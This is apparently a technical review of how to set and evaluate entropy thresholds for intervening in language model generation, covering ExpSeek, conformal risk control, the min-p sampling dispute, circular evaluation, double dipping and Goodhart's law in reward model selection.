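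Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 65.6% of 500 mathematics problems after this training, and 62.1% when Yang and colleagues removed the threshold. Ordinary training also gave 62.1%, so the method had no benefit without its threshold. But removing the threshold lets the program intervene at many more sentence ends, so the comparison doesn't show whether entropy was a good guide to where to intervene or whether any rule that intervened as rarely would have worked.

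When computation is limited, a researcher can start from a budget $b$ and choose the threshold so that the program intervenes at that share of tokens. On text without interventions, this is the quantile rule with $q = 1 - b$. A program can also adjust the threshold as it writes. Let $a_t$ be 1 if the trigger fires at token $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta(a_t - b)$$

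With $\eta = 0.01$ and a budget of 5%, each firing raises the threshold by 0.0095 nats and each token without one lowers it by 0.0005. The two balance at one firing in twenty. Adding up the updates over $N$ tokens gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} a_t - b = \frac{\theta_{N+1} - \theta_1}{\eta N}$$

If the threshold has moved by 1 nat after 10,000 tokens, the intervention rate is within one percentage point of the budget. This holds no matter how the text changes, but it doesn't ensure that the interventions help.

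### Fitting the threshold to labelled errors

None of these rules uses information about which tokens or steps were wrong. *ExpSeek* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, fits thresholds to labelled errors. It studies web agents, language models that search the web and read pages over several steps before answering. The signal is token entropy averaged over a whole step. When the trigger fires, a larger model reads the history and a collection of past mistakes and writes advice.

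To get labels, they had each agent attempt 170 questions five times and paired failed attempts with successful ones. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, then judged which steps of the failed attempts were wrong. All steps in successful attempts counted as right, including any mistakes from which the agent recovered. They fitted a logistic regression to the labelled steps:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid H) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wH + b)}}$$

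Here $b$ is the intercept, not the budget. The estimated probability of an error is one half at the threshold $\theta = -b/w$. Zhang and colleagues repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the steps and kept the middle 95% of the resulting thresholds. The program never intervenes when the uncertainty is below this interval, and always intervenes when it is above, unless the program intervened at the previous step. Within the interval, the probability of intervening rises linearly from 0 to 1.

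They fitted intermediate steps and answer steps separately. For Qwen3-8B, entropy distinguished wrong from right steps with an AUROC of 0.62 for intermediate steps and 0.72 for answers. They attribute the weaker result to exploration, which makes an agent uncertain even when it is doing nothing wrong. The interval for intermediate steps was 0.31 to 0.41 nats for Qwen3-8B and 0.88 to 1.38 for Qwen3-32B. These intervals don't overlap, even though the models belong to the same family and had the same task, so a fixed threshold that suits one model may be far off for another.

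The width of the interval shows how precisely the data determine the threshold, not how doubtful a particular step is. The interval would shrink with more labelled steps, and the trigger would approach a hard cutoff. The current interval is probably too narrow, because the resampling treats steps from the same attempt as independent.

The threshold also depends on the proportion of wrong steps the researchers include in the sample. Suppose they add more failed attempts, so that the ratio of wrong to right steps is multiplied by $m$ while the distribution of entropy within each group stays the same. The intercept then rises by $\ln m$ and the threshold falls by $(\ln m)/w$, even though entropy detects errors no better or worse than before.

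With guidance, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 32.2% to 41.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 45.3% for Qwen3-32B. The table compares triggers for Qwen3-8B on two of the benchmarks and includes the average time per question.

| When the agent receives guidance | GAIA accuracy | Time | xbench accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 29.1% | 67 s | 25.6% | 51 s |
| At every second step | 38.8% | 330 s | 36.4% | 300 s |
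| When Claude Sonnet 4 judges it necessary | 39.5% | 371 s | 36.6% | 315 s |
| When entropy is high | 36.9% | 128 s | 37.2% | 144 s |

Applying guidance when the entropy trigger fired took less than half as long as applying it at every second step, with similar accuracy, so the trigger's benefit here is speed. Most of the accuracy gain comes from the guidance itself. The trigger fired at 32% of the steps it checked on GAIA and 58% on xbench, so a fitted threshold doesn't keep the intervention rate constant across tasks either.

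### Weighing repairs against damage

The best threshold for intervening depends on how often the intervention fixes a wrong step and how often it breaks a correct one. It isn't necessarily an error probability of one half, though that is a natural threshold for classifying steps as right or wrong.

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 tokens are decisive errors. Intervening repairs an error 25% of the time and damages a sound token 2% of the time.

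| Tokens flagged | Errors among them | Repaired | Damaged | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 2 | 0.5 | 1.96 | −1.46 |
| 100 with the highest entropy | 12 | 3 | 1.76 | +1.24 |
| 300 with the highest entropy | 16 | 4 | 5.68 | −1.68 |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 19.6 | −14.6 |

Flagging 300 tokens catches more errors than flagging 100, but intervening at all 300 is worse than not intervening. The additional 200 tokens contain only four errors, so intervening at them fixes one error and introduces about four. We should therefore judge a lower threshold by the tokens it adds, not by the average over all flagged tokens.

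To derive a general condition, let $\pi$ be the probability that a token with a given entropy is an error, $r$ the repair rate and $d$ the damage rate. Let $B$ be the value of a repair, $C$ the cost of damage and $k$ the cost of the computation. Intervening is worthwhile if

$$\pi r B - (1-\pi)\,d\,C - k > 0$$

which is the same as

$$\pi > \frac{dC + k}{rB + dC}$$

If repairs and damage matter equally and computation is ignored, the required error rate in the example is $0.02/0.27$, or 7.4%. The first 100 tokens exceed it, with 12% errors, while the next 200 fall below it, with 2%. If the computation for each intervention counts as a hundredth of a repair, the required rate rises to 11.1%.

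If computation is free, the threshold from a logistic regression should therefore be

$$\theta = \frac{\ln\left(dC/rB\right) - b}{w}$$

This equals ExpSeek's $-b/w$ only when $rB = dC$. If the intervention repairs much more often than it damages, the best threshold is lower. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this when they tried 21 combinations of threshold and minimum gap between interventions for Qwen3-8B on GAIA. Accuracy rose as the threshold fell and then levelled off. It was 43.0% with about two interventions per question, compared with 36.9% at the fitted threshold. Some of this difference may be luck, because 43.0% is a high score picked from 21 on the same questions.

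We can also calculate how good a signal has to be. Lowering the threshold adds sound tokens and errors, and the trade is worthwhile as long as

$$\frac{\text{added share of all errors}}{\text{added share of all sound tokens}} > \frac{(1-\rho)\,d\,C}{\rho\, r B}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of tokens that are errors. In the example, the right-hand side is 3.92. The first 100 tokens include 60% of the errors and 9% of the sound tokens, a ratio of 6.7. The next 200 include another 20% of each, a ratio of 1.

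The signal in this example is good, with an AUROC of at least 0.8. Suppose instead that the scores of errors and sound tokens are normally distributed with the same spread. At an AUROC of 0.72, the best threshold would flag about 21 of the 1,000 tokens, for a net gain of only 0.15 repairs. At 0.62, it would flag about four tokens in 10,000, so the program would almost never intervene. A trigger with a modest AUROC can therefore be useful when errors are common or damage is rare, but is nearly worthless otherwise. These figures don't apply to ExpSeek, where errors are far more common than 2% and advice may do less damage.

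The example assumes one repair rate for all tokens. An intervention might work well at moderate entropy but badly at very high entropy, in which case the best rule would intervene only between a lower and an upper threshold. The example also counts tokens rather than answers, although a second damaged token does no further harm if the answer is already wrong.

Estimating the repair and damage rates requires trials in which the program intervenes at some tokens and leaves similar ones alone. ExpSeek produces such trials as a by-product, because it decides at random whether to guide a step whose entropy falls within the threshold interval. Comparing final answers after guided and unguided steps of the same entropy would estimate how much guidance helps near the threshold.

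### How interventions make a threshold drift

Researchers usually fit the threshold on text generated without interventions. Once the trigger is active, each intervention changes the text that follows, so later token entropies no longer come from the distribution used for the fit.

This happened in ExpSeek. For Qwen3-8B, guidance raised the entropy of intermediate steps and lowered that of answer steps. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the agent exploring more widely before settling on an answer with more confidence. But they had fitted both thresholds to unguided attempts. With guidance, intermediate steps exceed their threshold more often even if the agent makes no more errors than before, and wrong answers are less likely to exceed theirs.

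Such changes can reinforce themselves. Let $b$ be the share of tokens above the threshold in untouched text, and suppose that each intervention causes $m$ further firings on average. The intervention rate $\beta$ then satisfies $\beta = b + m\beta$, so

$$\beta = \frac{b}{1-m}$$

A threshold set for an intervention rate of 5% produces a rate of 10% if $m = 0.5$. If interventions make later text less uncertain and $m = -0.5$, the rate is 3.3%. A budget that adjusts during generation corrects the rate, but the meaning of the threshold may also have changed. If interventions repair many of the high-entropy errors, a larger share of the remaining errors occur at low entropy, so entropy predicts them less well.

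One remedy is to refit the threshold on text generated with the trigger active, and repeat until the threshold stops changing. The final threshold then suits the text generated with it. It still may not be the best threshold, because a different one could lead to different text with fewer errors.

### Conformal risk control

Drift is a particular problem for methods that promise a maximum error rate. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes one, which chooses a threshold from calibration examples and guarantees that the expected loss on a new example will not exceed a chosen level $\alpha$. It requires a loss that never increases as some setting $\lambda$ increases. For an entropy trigger, $\lambda$ could be $-\theta$, so that a higher $\lambda$ makes the trigger fire more readily. The loss $L_i(\lambda)$ could be 1 if answer $i$ contains a decisive error at which the trigger fails to fire,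 and 0 otherwise. With $n$ calibration answers, the method picks

$$\hat{\lambda} = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}$$

With 199 calibration answers and $\alpha = 0.1$, the chosen threshold is the highest entropy threshold that misses an error in at most 19 of them. The probability of a miss in the next answer is then at most 10%. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new answers, so the threshold from a particular calibration set can miss errors in more than 10% of new answers.

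The guarantee holds however poor the signal is, but a poor signal leads to a threshold at which the trigger fires almost everywhere. The guarantee also requires the calibration answers and the new answer to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Tokens within one answer are not exchangeable, so each calibration example has to be a whole answer. Whole answers aren't exchangeable either if the model wrote the calibration answers without interventions but writes the new one with them.

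The guarantee can still hold if the program stops the first time the trigger fires, for example by passing the question to a person. No intervention has changed the text before that point, so none has affected whether the trigger fires in time. The guarantee fails when the program intervenes and the model continues writing.

The basic method also can't directly control the share of wrong final answers, because firing the trigger more often reduces missed errors but may not reduce that share. In the invented example, flagging 100 tokens helped and flagging 300 did harm, so the share of wrong answers would first fall and then rise.

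*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to the software tools that language models call, gives a limit on the damage from drift. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L] \le \alpha + \text{TV}(P, Q)$$

Here $P$ is the calibration distribution, $Q$ is the distribution in use, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a distance of 0.3, the expected loss could be as high as 0.4. The distance is hard to estimate for long texts, and many small changes can make it large.

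*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends the guarantee to a changed distribution, given a weight for each example equal to its probability in use divided by its probability in calibration. For an intervention that only changes next-token probabilities, a program could compute this ratio token by token. But the ratios multiply, so a few texts soon have most of the weight. The effective number of examples is roughly $n$ divided by the mean squared weight. If each of 50 interventions multiplies the mean squared weight by 1.1, it grows to about 117, and the effective number for 1,000 calibration texts is about nine. When an intervention adds a document to the prompt, the model may write sentences it would almost never have written otherwise, and reweighting the calibration texts can't correct for that.

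Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, address the case where the threshold itself changes the data. Their example is a bank whose lending rules affect how people spend, which in turn changes the data that the bank uses to predict defaults. They start at a safe threshold, collect data with it in force, and then relax it in steps. In their notation, a larger $\lambda$ is more cautious, and a new value $\lambda$ is acceptable if

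$$\hat{R}(\lambda_{\text{old}}, \lambda) + c + \tau(\lambda_{\text{old}} - \lambda) \le \alpha$$

The first term is the loss that $\lambda$ would have had on data collected under the old threshold. The second allows for sampling error, and the third for the change in the data that the new threshold will cause. The constant $\tau$ must be larger than the true sensitivity of the data to the threshold. That sensitivity is usually unknown, so users have to choose $\tau$ using their knowledge of the problem.

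Li and colleagues tested the method on credit default, not on language models. The method also assumes that some threshold has zero loss. A bank can avoid all defaults by refusing every loan, but a program that intervenes at every token still damages some of them. If the loss counts wrong final answers, an entropy trigger may have no zero-loss threshold to start from.

### Tuning on the test set

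Most researchers choose a threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the best score. If they do this on the same problems they use for the reported score, that score will be too high on average, even when the threshold makes no difference. Suppose every setting has the same true accuracy, and the measured scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of about two points. The best of two settings will score 1.1 points too high on average, and the best of twenty will score 3.7 points too high. A new method with twenty settings would then beat an equally good baseline with two settings by 2.6 points on average.

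Choosing the setting on separate problems removes this bias. Zhang and colleagues fitted ExpSeek's thresholds to a quarter of one benchmark and tested them on the rest and on three other benchmarks. They also kept 36.9% as their main GAIA result, although their later sweep found higher scores. In the Guided-RLVR ablations, by contrast, Yang and colleagues evaluated each variant on the same 500 test problems, using the best checkpoint saved during training. If they picked the checkpoints by test accuracy, all of those scores are somewhat too high, and differences of a point or two are uncertain.

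The amount of tuning also affects the comparison. A method that intervenes on uncertainty may have a threshold, a window length and a strength to tune, while its baseline has only a strength or nothing. For a fair comparison, researchers could try the same number of settings for each method, choose each method's settings on held-out data, and run the test once. A baseline that steers at every token might work best at a lower strength than a method that steers at selected tokens, so using the selective method's strength for both would put the baseline at a disadvantage.

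### The dispute over min-p

Min-p sampling is a well-documented example of both problems. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed it as a way to adapt the list of candidate tokens to the model's confidence. It keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the leading token's:

$$p_i \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}$$

"Turning Up the Heat" recommends a $p_{\text{base}}$ between 0.05 and 0.1 for min-p sampling. If one token has probability 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, a $p_{\text{base}}$ of 0.1 sets the cutoff at $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. Min-p then keeps only the top token, whereas top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ keeps 41 tokens.

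If the program applies the temperature first, the rule keeps more tokens as the temperature rises. It keeps a token when the ratio of the token's original probability to the leading token's is at least $p_{\text{base}}^{\,T}$. This limit is 0.1 at temperature 1 and 0.01 at temperature 2. In the example the ratio is 0.02, so the rule keeps all 51 tokens at temperature 2.

Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improved both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. The table shows some of their results for Mistral 7B, with $p = 0.9$ for top-p.

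| Temperature | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 29.2% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 25.0% | 25.9% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 24.8% | 28.1% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 6.5% | 26.3% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.5% | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Min-p has a large advantage over top-p at high temperatures, but both work best at temperature 0.7, where they perform about equally. At temperature 3, min-p kept the model answering in a usable form when top-p did not, but its score of 24.6% on GPQA is no better than guessing among the four options.

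Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, examined the data and code behind these claims. In the tests where a language model judged creative writing, they found min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as plain temperature sampling. The min-p paper also reported the higher of two scores for min-p and the lower of two for top-p. Min-p won 52.01% of comparisons against a reference sampler at one setting and 50.14% at the other, while top-p won 50.43% and 50.07%. The difference is 1.6 points between their better scores and 0.07 between their worse ones.

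They then tuned the samplers equally on GSM8K. They tested 18 versions of Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, at 31 temperatures and with six settings each for min-p, top-p and top-k. For each sampler, they drew random subsets of up to 100 settings, recorded the best score in each subset, and averaged these scores over 150 draws. With subsets of equal size, min-p generally did no better than the others. This procedure still picks the best score on the test problems, but min-p, top-p and top-k have the same number of chances to score well by luck.

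The sweep is a weaker test of the claim about high temperatures. School mathematics problems have one right answer, so the best scores tend to come at low temperatures, where all the samplers behave alike and, at temperature zero, identically. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p can sometimes help at higher temperatures, but point out that absolute performance is worse there.

They also reanalysed the human ratings. The original study had collected scores for plain temperature sampling but left them out. It had also pooled all the settings into one statistical test, including one that used top-p with $p = 0.1$, which severely restricts token choice. Among the settings meant to produce diverse text, min-p was significantly better in one of twelve comparisons after correction for multiple testing.

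Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding the missing scores and running a second human study with a different implementation and less restrictive top-p settings, according to their critic Schaeffer (2025) in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. In that study, min-p led mainly at high temperatures, where ratings were lower than the best scores at temperature 1. Nguyen and colleagues also objected that the sweep had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. Schaeffer and colleagues, who had copied the format from the original code, repeated the sweep with the standard one. The results hardly changed, although min-p now did better for two Gemma models.

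A later version of the min-p paper defends comparing samplers at fixed temperatures on the grounds that users often choose a temperature first. Such a comparison is reasonable for someone who needs a high temperature for varied fiction, but it doesn't support a general claim of better quality. The later version also plots accuracy against diversity across settings, which is a fairer way to compare samplers that trade one for the other.

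## What makes an evaluation circular

Tuning on the test problems inflates a score even when the outcome measure is good. The measure can also make an evaluation circular, as when researchers judge an entropy-triggered method by how much it lowers entropy.

An evaluation is circular if it judges a method by a measure that the method's own selection or steering would improve even without progress toward the real goal. If the goal is correct answers, an intervention that did nothing for correctness would leave the share of correct answers on fresh problems unchanged, so using that measure is not circular. The same intervention would probably still lower average entropy, so judging it by entropy would be circular. A method with a circular evaluation may still work, but the evaluation can't show whether it does.

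### Double dipping

Statisticians worried about this long before language models existed. *Double dipping* is their term for using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the statistical remedies, quotes Koopmans's 1949 remark that "we constantly take hints from the data" about which hypotheses to test on those same data.

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) showed how badly circularity can distort results in brain research. A brain scan typically measures activity at about 100,000 locations, called voxels, and researchers often select the relevant ones before studying them further. Kriegeskorte and colleagues consider this legitimate if the result is statistically independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. That is, if there is no real effect, the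 way researchers chose the voxels must not make them more likely to find one.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues' main example uses scans of people who looked at pictures of objects. In one task the participants judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the scans to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then divided the scans into a training half and a test half, and tried to identify the condition in the test half by comparing its activity patterns with those in the training half. They could identify both the kind of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

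They then replaced the scans with random numbers and got equivalent results. Splitting the data into training and test halves had not prevented this, because they had used both halves to select the voxels. When they selected voxels using only the training half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. The circular analysis had exaggerated a real effect for the kind of object and produced a false effect for the task that looked similar.

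Kriegeskorte and colleagues also examined all 134 studies that used this kind of scan and appeared in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one analysis of this type in 57 (42%) and could not tell for another 20. They don't conclude that the papers' main claims are wrong, since some distortions may be small or affect only side results.

### Lower entropy with the same answer

The simplest circular evaluation of a language model lowers the temperature and counts the drop in entropy as an improvement. Suppose a model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an entropy of 1.03 nats. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, which reduces the entropy to 0.85 nats. Greedy decoding picks the first candidate in both cases, so lowering the temperature at every token reduces the entropy without changing the answer.

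This works for any prompt, because the derivative of entropy with respect to temperature is

$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\text{Var}(z)}{T^3}$$

where $\text{Var}(z)$ is the variance of the logits, weighted by the candidates' probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all the candidates are equally likely. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces entropy whether the answer is right or wrong. At a temperature of 0.1, the entropy in the example would be only 0.04 nats.

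Replacing entropy with another measure of uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the surprisal of the chosen token from 0.69 to 0.42 nats and raises its margin over the runner-up from 0.20 to 0.42. If every token in a text had this distribution, perplexity would fall from 2.00 to 1.52. A paper could report these as three separate improvements, although the lower temperature caused all three and the answer hasn't changed.

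A partial remedy is to score the finished text with the original model at temperature 1. Since the text is the same, so is its score, and the apparent improvement disappears. This also works for an intervention that sharpens the distribution without changing which token ranks first. It fails when the method chooses among several answers. If a program writes ten answers and keeps the one that is most predictable under the original model, that answer will score well when the same model rescores it, because it was selected for being predictable.

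### Choosing the best of several answers

How much a circular measure exaggerates a signal's usefulness depends on how the measure's errors relate to the signal's errors. Let $U$ be the true quality of an answer, in standard deviations from the average. The signal is $U + B$ and the outcome measure is $U + B'$, where $B$ and $B'$ are their errors. If the signal is based on entropy, with the sign reversed so that higher values mean more certainty, $B$ might reflect how familiar the phrasing is.

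Suppose quality $U$ and the errors $B$ and $B'$ are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and neither error is related to quality. Both errors have variance $b^2$, and the correlation between them is $r$. A program writes $n$ independent answers and keeps the one with the highest signal.

The signal has variance $1 + b^2$, so the highest of the $n$ signals is on average $c\sqrt{1+b^2}$, where $c$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal variables:

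$$c = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,\phi(x)\,dx$$

Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. For ten answers, $c$ is 1.54. When an answer has signal $s$, the expected value of the outcome measure is $s$ multiplied by the covariance of the measure and the signal and divided by the variance of the signal:

$$\mathbb{E}[U + B' \mid U + B = s] = \frac{1 + r b^2}{1 + b^2}\,s$$

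Substituting the average highest signal for $s$ gives the improvement in the outcome measure:

$$c\,\frac{1 + r b^2}{\sqrt{1 + b^2}}$$

The same calculation for $U$ alone gives a true improvement of $c/\sqrt{1+b^2}$. The measure therefore multiplies the true improvement by $1 + rb^2$. If the errors are uncorrelated, even a very noisy measure gives the right improvement on average. If the researcher uses the signal itself as the measure, $r$ is 1 and the exaggeration is greatest. The table shows the results for ten answers.

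| Standard deviation of the errors, $b$ | True improvement | Measured, $r = 0.5$ | Measured by the signal itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.63 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2.06 | 3.44 |

Choosing the best of the ten answers by true quality would gain 1.54 on average, the most any method of choosing among them could achieve. With $b = 1$, however, the gain measured by the signal is 2.18. Making the signal worse by increasing $b$ from 0.5 to 2 halves the true improvement but doubles the measured one.

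Expressing the gain in standard deviations of the signal doesn't help either, because the gain is then always 1.54, even if the signal has nothing to do with quality. The same mistake, made with voxels instead of answers, produces apparent effects from random numbers.

The exaggeration can also reverse a comparison. Suppose one program chooses by entropy, with $b = 1$, and another chooses by a better signal, with $b = 0.5$ and errors unrelated to those of entropy. The second program gains more in true quality, 1.38 versus 1.09. But if we score both programs by entropy, the first appears to gain 2.18 while the second stays at 1.38, so the worse program ranks higher.

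These numbers are illustrations, because real entropies are skewed and their errors probably depend on quality. But any measure that tends to be wrong about the same answers as the signal will make the method look better than it is.

### Three routes to a circular result

A measure can share errors with the signal because they are the same quantity, because something else affects both, or because the researcher selected and tested on the same data.

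The same quantity often appears under another name, as when a program intervenes on entropy and reports perplexity. In biology, *Reducing double-dipping in single-cell topic models with three-way count splitting* (2026) criticises a similar practice in software that groups genes by their activity in individual cells. Each model assigns coordinates to the cells, and published evaluations often score how well those coordinates separate the clusters of cells. A model could improve this score by moving the clusters further apart, without learning anything about the cells.

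*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel et al., 2025) gives an example from search engines. BM25 is a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. If researchers counted BM25's top ten documents as the relevant ones, BM25 would get a perfect score. Nobody would accept this evaluation, but something similar happens when a language model both ranks the documents and grades the ranking. In the paper's test, reranking documents with the grader improved results according to human assessors, but some systems scored over 0.95 with the grader and 0.72 or less with the human assessors.

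Circularity is harder to notice when something else affects both the signal and the measure, because the measure appears independent. Suppose a program selects low-perplexity answers and a second language model grades them. Dietz and colleagues report that such graders tend to give higher scores to text that resembles their own output, in effect rewarding predictability. The program would then score well by choosing predictable text, even if it was no more correct. A grader from a different model family should share fewer errors with the signal, but Dietz and colleagues warn that the bias may persist because different models learn from much of the same text.

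A partial overlap is enough to produce false results. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They selected voxels that were more active in A than in D, then tested whether the selected region was more active in A than in B. At the 5% level, a valid test would find a difference in about five of 100 simulations, but this one found a difference in 20. The selection favoured voxels where noise raised the measurement for A, and that noise also affected the comparison with B. The bias remained even though they used a strict statistical threshold to find the region and correctly identified an active area.

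Researchers can estimate the shared error from human ratings of a sample of answers. After putting the ratings, the signal and the automatic grade on a common scale, they can subtract the rating from both the signal and the grade, then correlate the two differences. If the same rating were used in both subtractions, its errors would create some correlation, so it is better to use a separate rating for each.

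The same formula covers tuning on the test set, even when the measure itself is good. Here $U$ is a setting's true accuracy and $B$ is the amount its score is raised or lowered by chance because of the particular test problems. The reported score includes the same chance effect that influenced the choice of setting, so $r$ is 1, whereas scoring on new problems would make $r$ 0.

Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. With three equally good options, the overstatement is 0.85 standard deviations of the noise, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. It is smaller when the options differ. In a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54 when the true values of three options are one unit apart, 0.21 when they are two apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. Threshold sweeps are usually closer to the equal-options case, since neighbouring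 thresholds often have similar true accuracy. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) argues that AI can also increase the number of settings researchers try, by making each attempt easier.

A trigger also selects which drafts are measured, so comparing them before and after an intervention is unreliable. Suppose a program flags drafts with high perplexity, has the model revise them, and finds that perplexity fell. If half the variance in perplexity comes from the question and half from chance in the draft, drafts two standard deviations above the mean would average only one above it if the model simply answered the same questions again. The program would report a large fall even if the instruction to revise had no effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the same error in a study that groups neurons by their activity before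 a treatment. Activity in the neurons that started low then appears to increase in response to the treatment.

Keeping the least uncertain of several continuations makes the fall in uncertainty larger. If the original text and $k$ continuations all come from the same distribution, the least uncertain continuation is less uncertain than the original with probability $k/(k+1)$, which is 80% for four continuations. Selection could therefore explain most or all of the 82% in jonahsamost's experiment.

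Dividing the data prevents this only if the two parts have independent noise. *Reducing double-dipping in single-cell topic models with three-way count splitting* tested its software on genes whose measurements had been shuffled to remove any real effect. At the 5% significance level, reusing the data gave false positives in 36% of tests, and an ordinary split into two parts gave 38%. The two-part split failed because the model used the tested gene's held-out measurement when it assigned cells to groups. A three-way split reduced the rate to between 5.7% and 7.7%, depending on the model.

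Whether test data are independent also depends on the claim. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that scanning the same people again is enough for a claim about those people, as long as the noise in the new scans is independent of the noise in the first. Similarly, if a researcher chooses a threshold using one set of attempts at 30 competition problems and tests it on new attempts at the same problems, the result is a fair estimate for those 30 problems. The estimate could still be too high for other problems, because the threshold may suit peculiarities of those 30.

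### Goodhart's law and contamination

Circular evaluation is related to Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People often describe circular evaluation as a case of this law, but either can occur without the other.

Goodhart's law concerns what happens to the real goal when someone optimises a substitute for it. Gao and colleagues studied this with reward models, which score a language model's answers to predict what people would prefer. They treated one large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then generated many answers to each prompt and kept the one that a smaller model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the true score first rose and later fell, although the smaller model's score kept rising.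 They fitted the true score with

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for each reward model. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and selecting harder after that makes the answers worse.

This experiment demonstrates Goodhart's law with a non-circular evaluation. Gao and colleagues could see the decline because they measured the answers by the true standard rather than by the score used for selection. If they had reported only the smaller model's score, they would have seen steady progress. In the temperature example, by contrast, the evaluation is circular, but optimising the measure does no harm because the answers stay the same.

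The selection formula above covers only the mildest form of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues derive the same relationship for a score equal to true quality plus independent noise. Each additional point of score then brings, on average, this much true quality:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With $b = 1$, this is half a point. In this model, true quality never falls as the score rises, so the decline in the experiment must have another cause, such as noise with a different distribution or answers that exploit specific weaknesses in the reward model. A circular evaluation can hide that decline as well as exaggerate an improvement.

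More recent work supports the simple model as a description of how much selection can improve true quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat answers as draws from a normal distribution and assume that selection relies on noisy comparisons. They conclude that true quality grows roughly with the square root of the allowed divergence or of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever is smaller. In tests with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, this rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Once the training data become the limit, stronger selection can raise the score further without improving quality.

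Goodhart's law is also a reason not to validate a measure only on untouched text. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) notes that a substitute measure seems good if it correlates with the goal across randomly chosen candidates. Finding that entropy predicts errors in ordinary text, for example with an AUROC of 0.75, shows this kind of correlation. It doesn't show that entropy still predicts errors in text that a program has chosen or altered to lower its entropy.

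Circularity differs from contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers were in the model's training data and the model can repeat memorised answers. Contamination raises the accuracy of both the unmodified and the modified model, so the comparison may still be fair, although a method that helps the model recall memorised text would gain more. Circularity directly inflates the difference between the two. New problems would prevent contamination, but an evaluation that measures entropy would still be circular, because lowering the temperature would reduce entropy on the new problems too. Human graders would remove the circularity but would still mark memorised answers as correct.

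Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, also separates circularity from Goodhart's law and contamination, but uses the word for a slower, field-wide process. He argues that when researchers keep building systems to do well on a benchmark, they gradually come to define the ability by what the benchmark measures. An evaluation of an entropy-triggered method can be circular the first time anyone runs it. But if papers routinely reported lower entropy as better reasoning, they could eventually produce the kind of circularity Kalaitzidis describes.

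### When lower entropy is the goal

Entropy is a fair measure if lower uncertainty is itself the goal and the claim is only about the distribution. The evaluation then passes the test, because any intervention that lowers entropy also advances the goal. Dietz and colleagues make a similar exception for BM25. If engineers want a faster program that returns the same documents as BM25, agreement with BM25 is the right measure.

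*Shorthand for Thought* (2026) shortens a model's reasoning by replacing common phrases with single tokens, called supertokens. It claims that once such a phrase has begun, the rest is easy to predict. The paper tested this on 10,000 reasoning texts, using QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, both to write the texts and to score them. After the first token, entropy in two-token phrases was 33% lower than in text outside the phrases, and in phrases of 16 tokens or more it was 79% lower. Using one model for both tasks is reasonable here because the claim is about how predictable these phrases are to the model that writes them.

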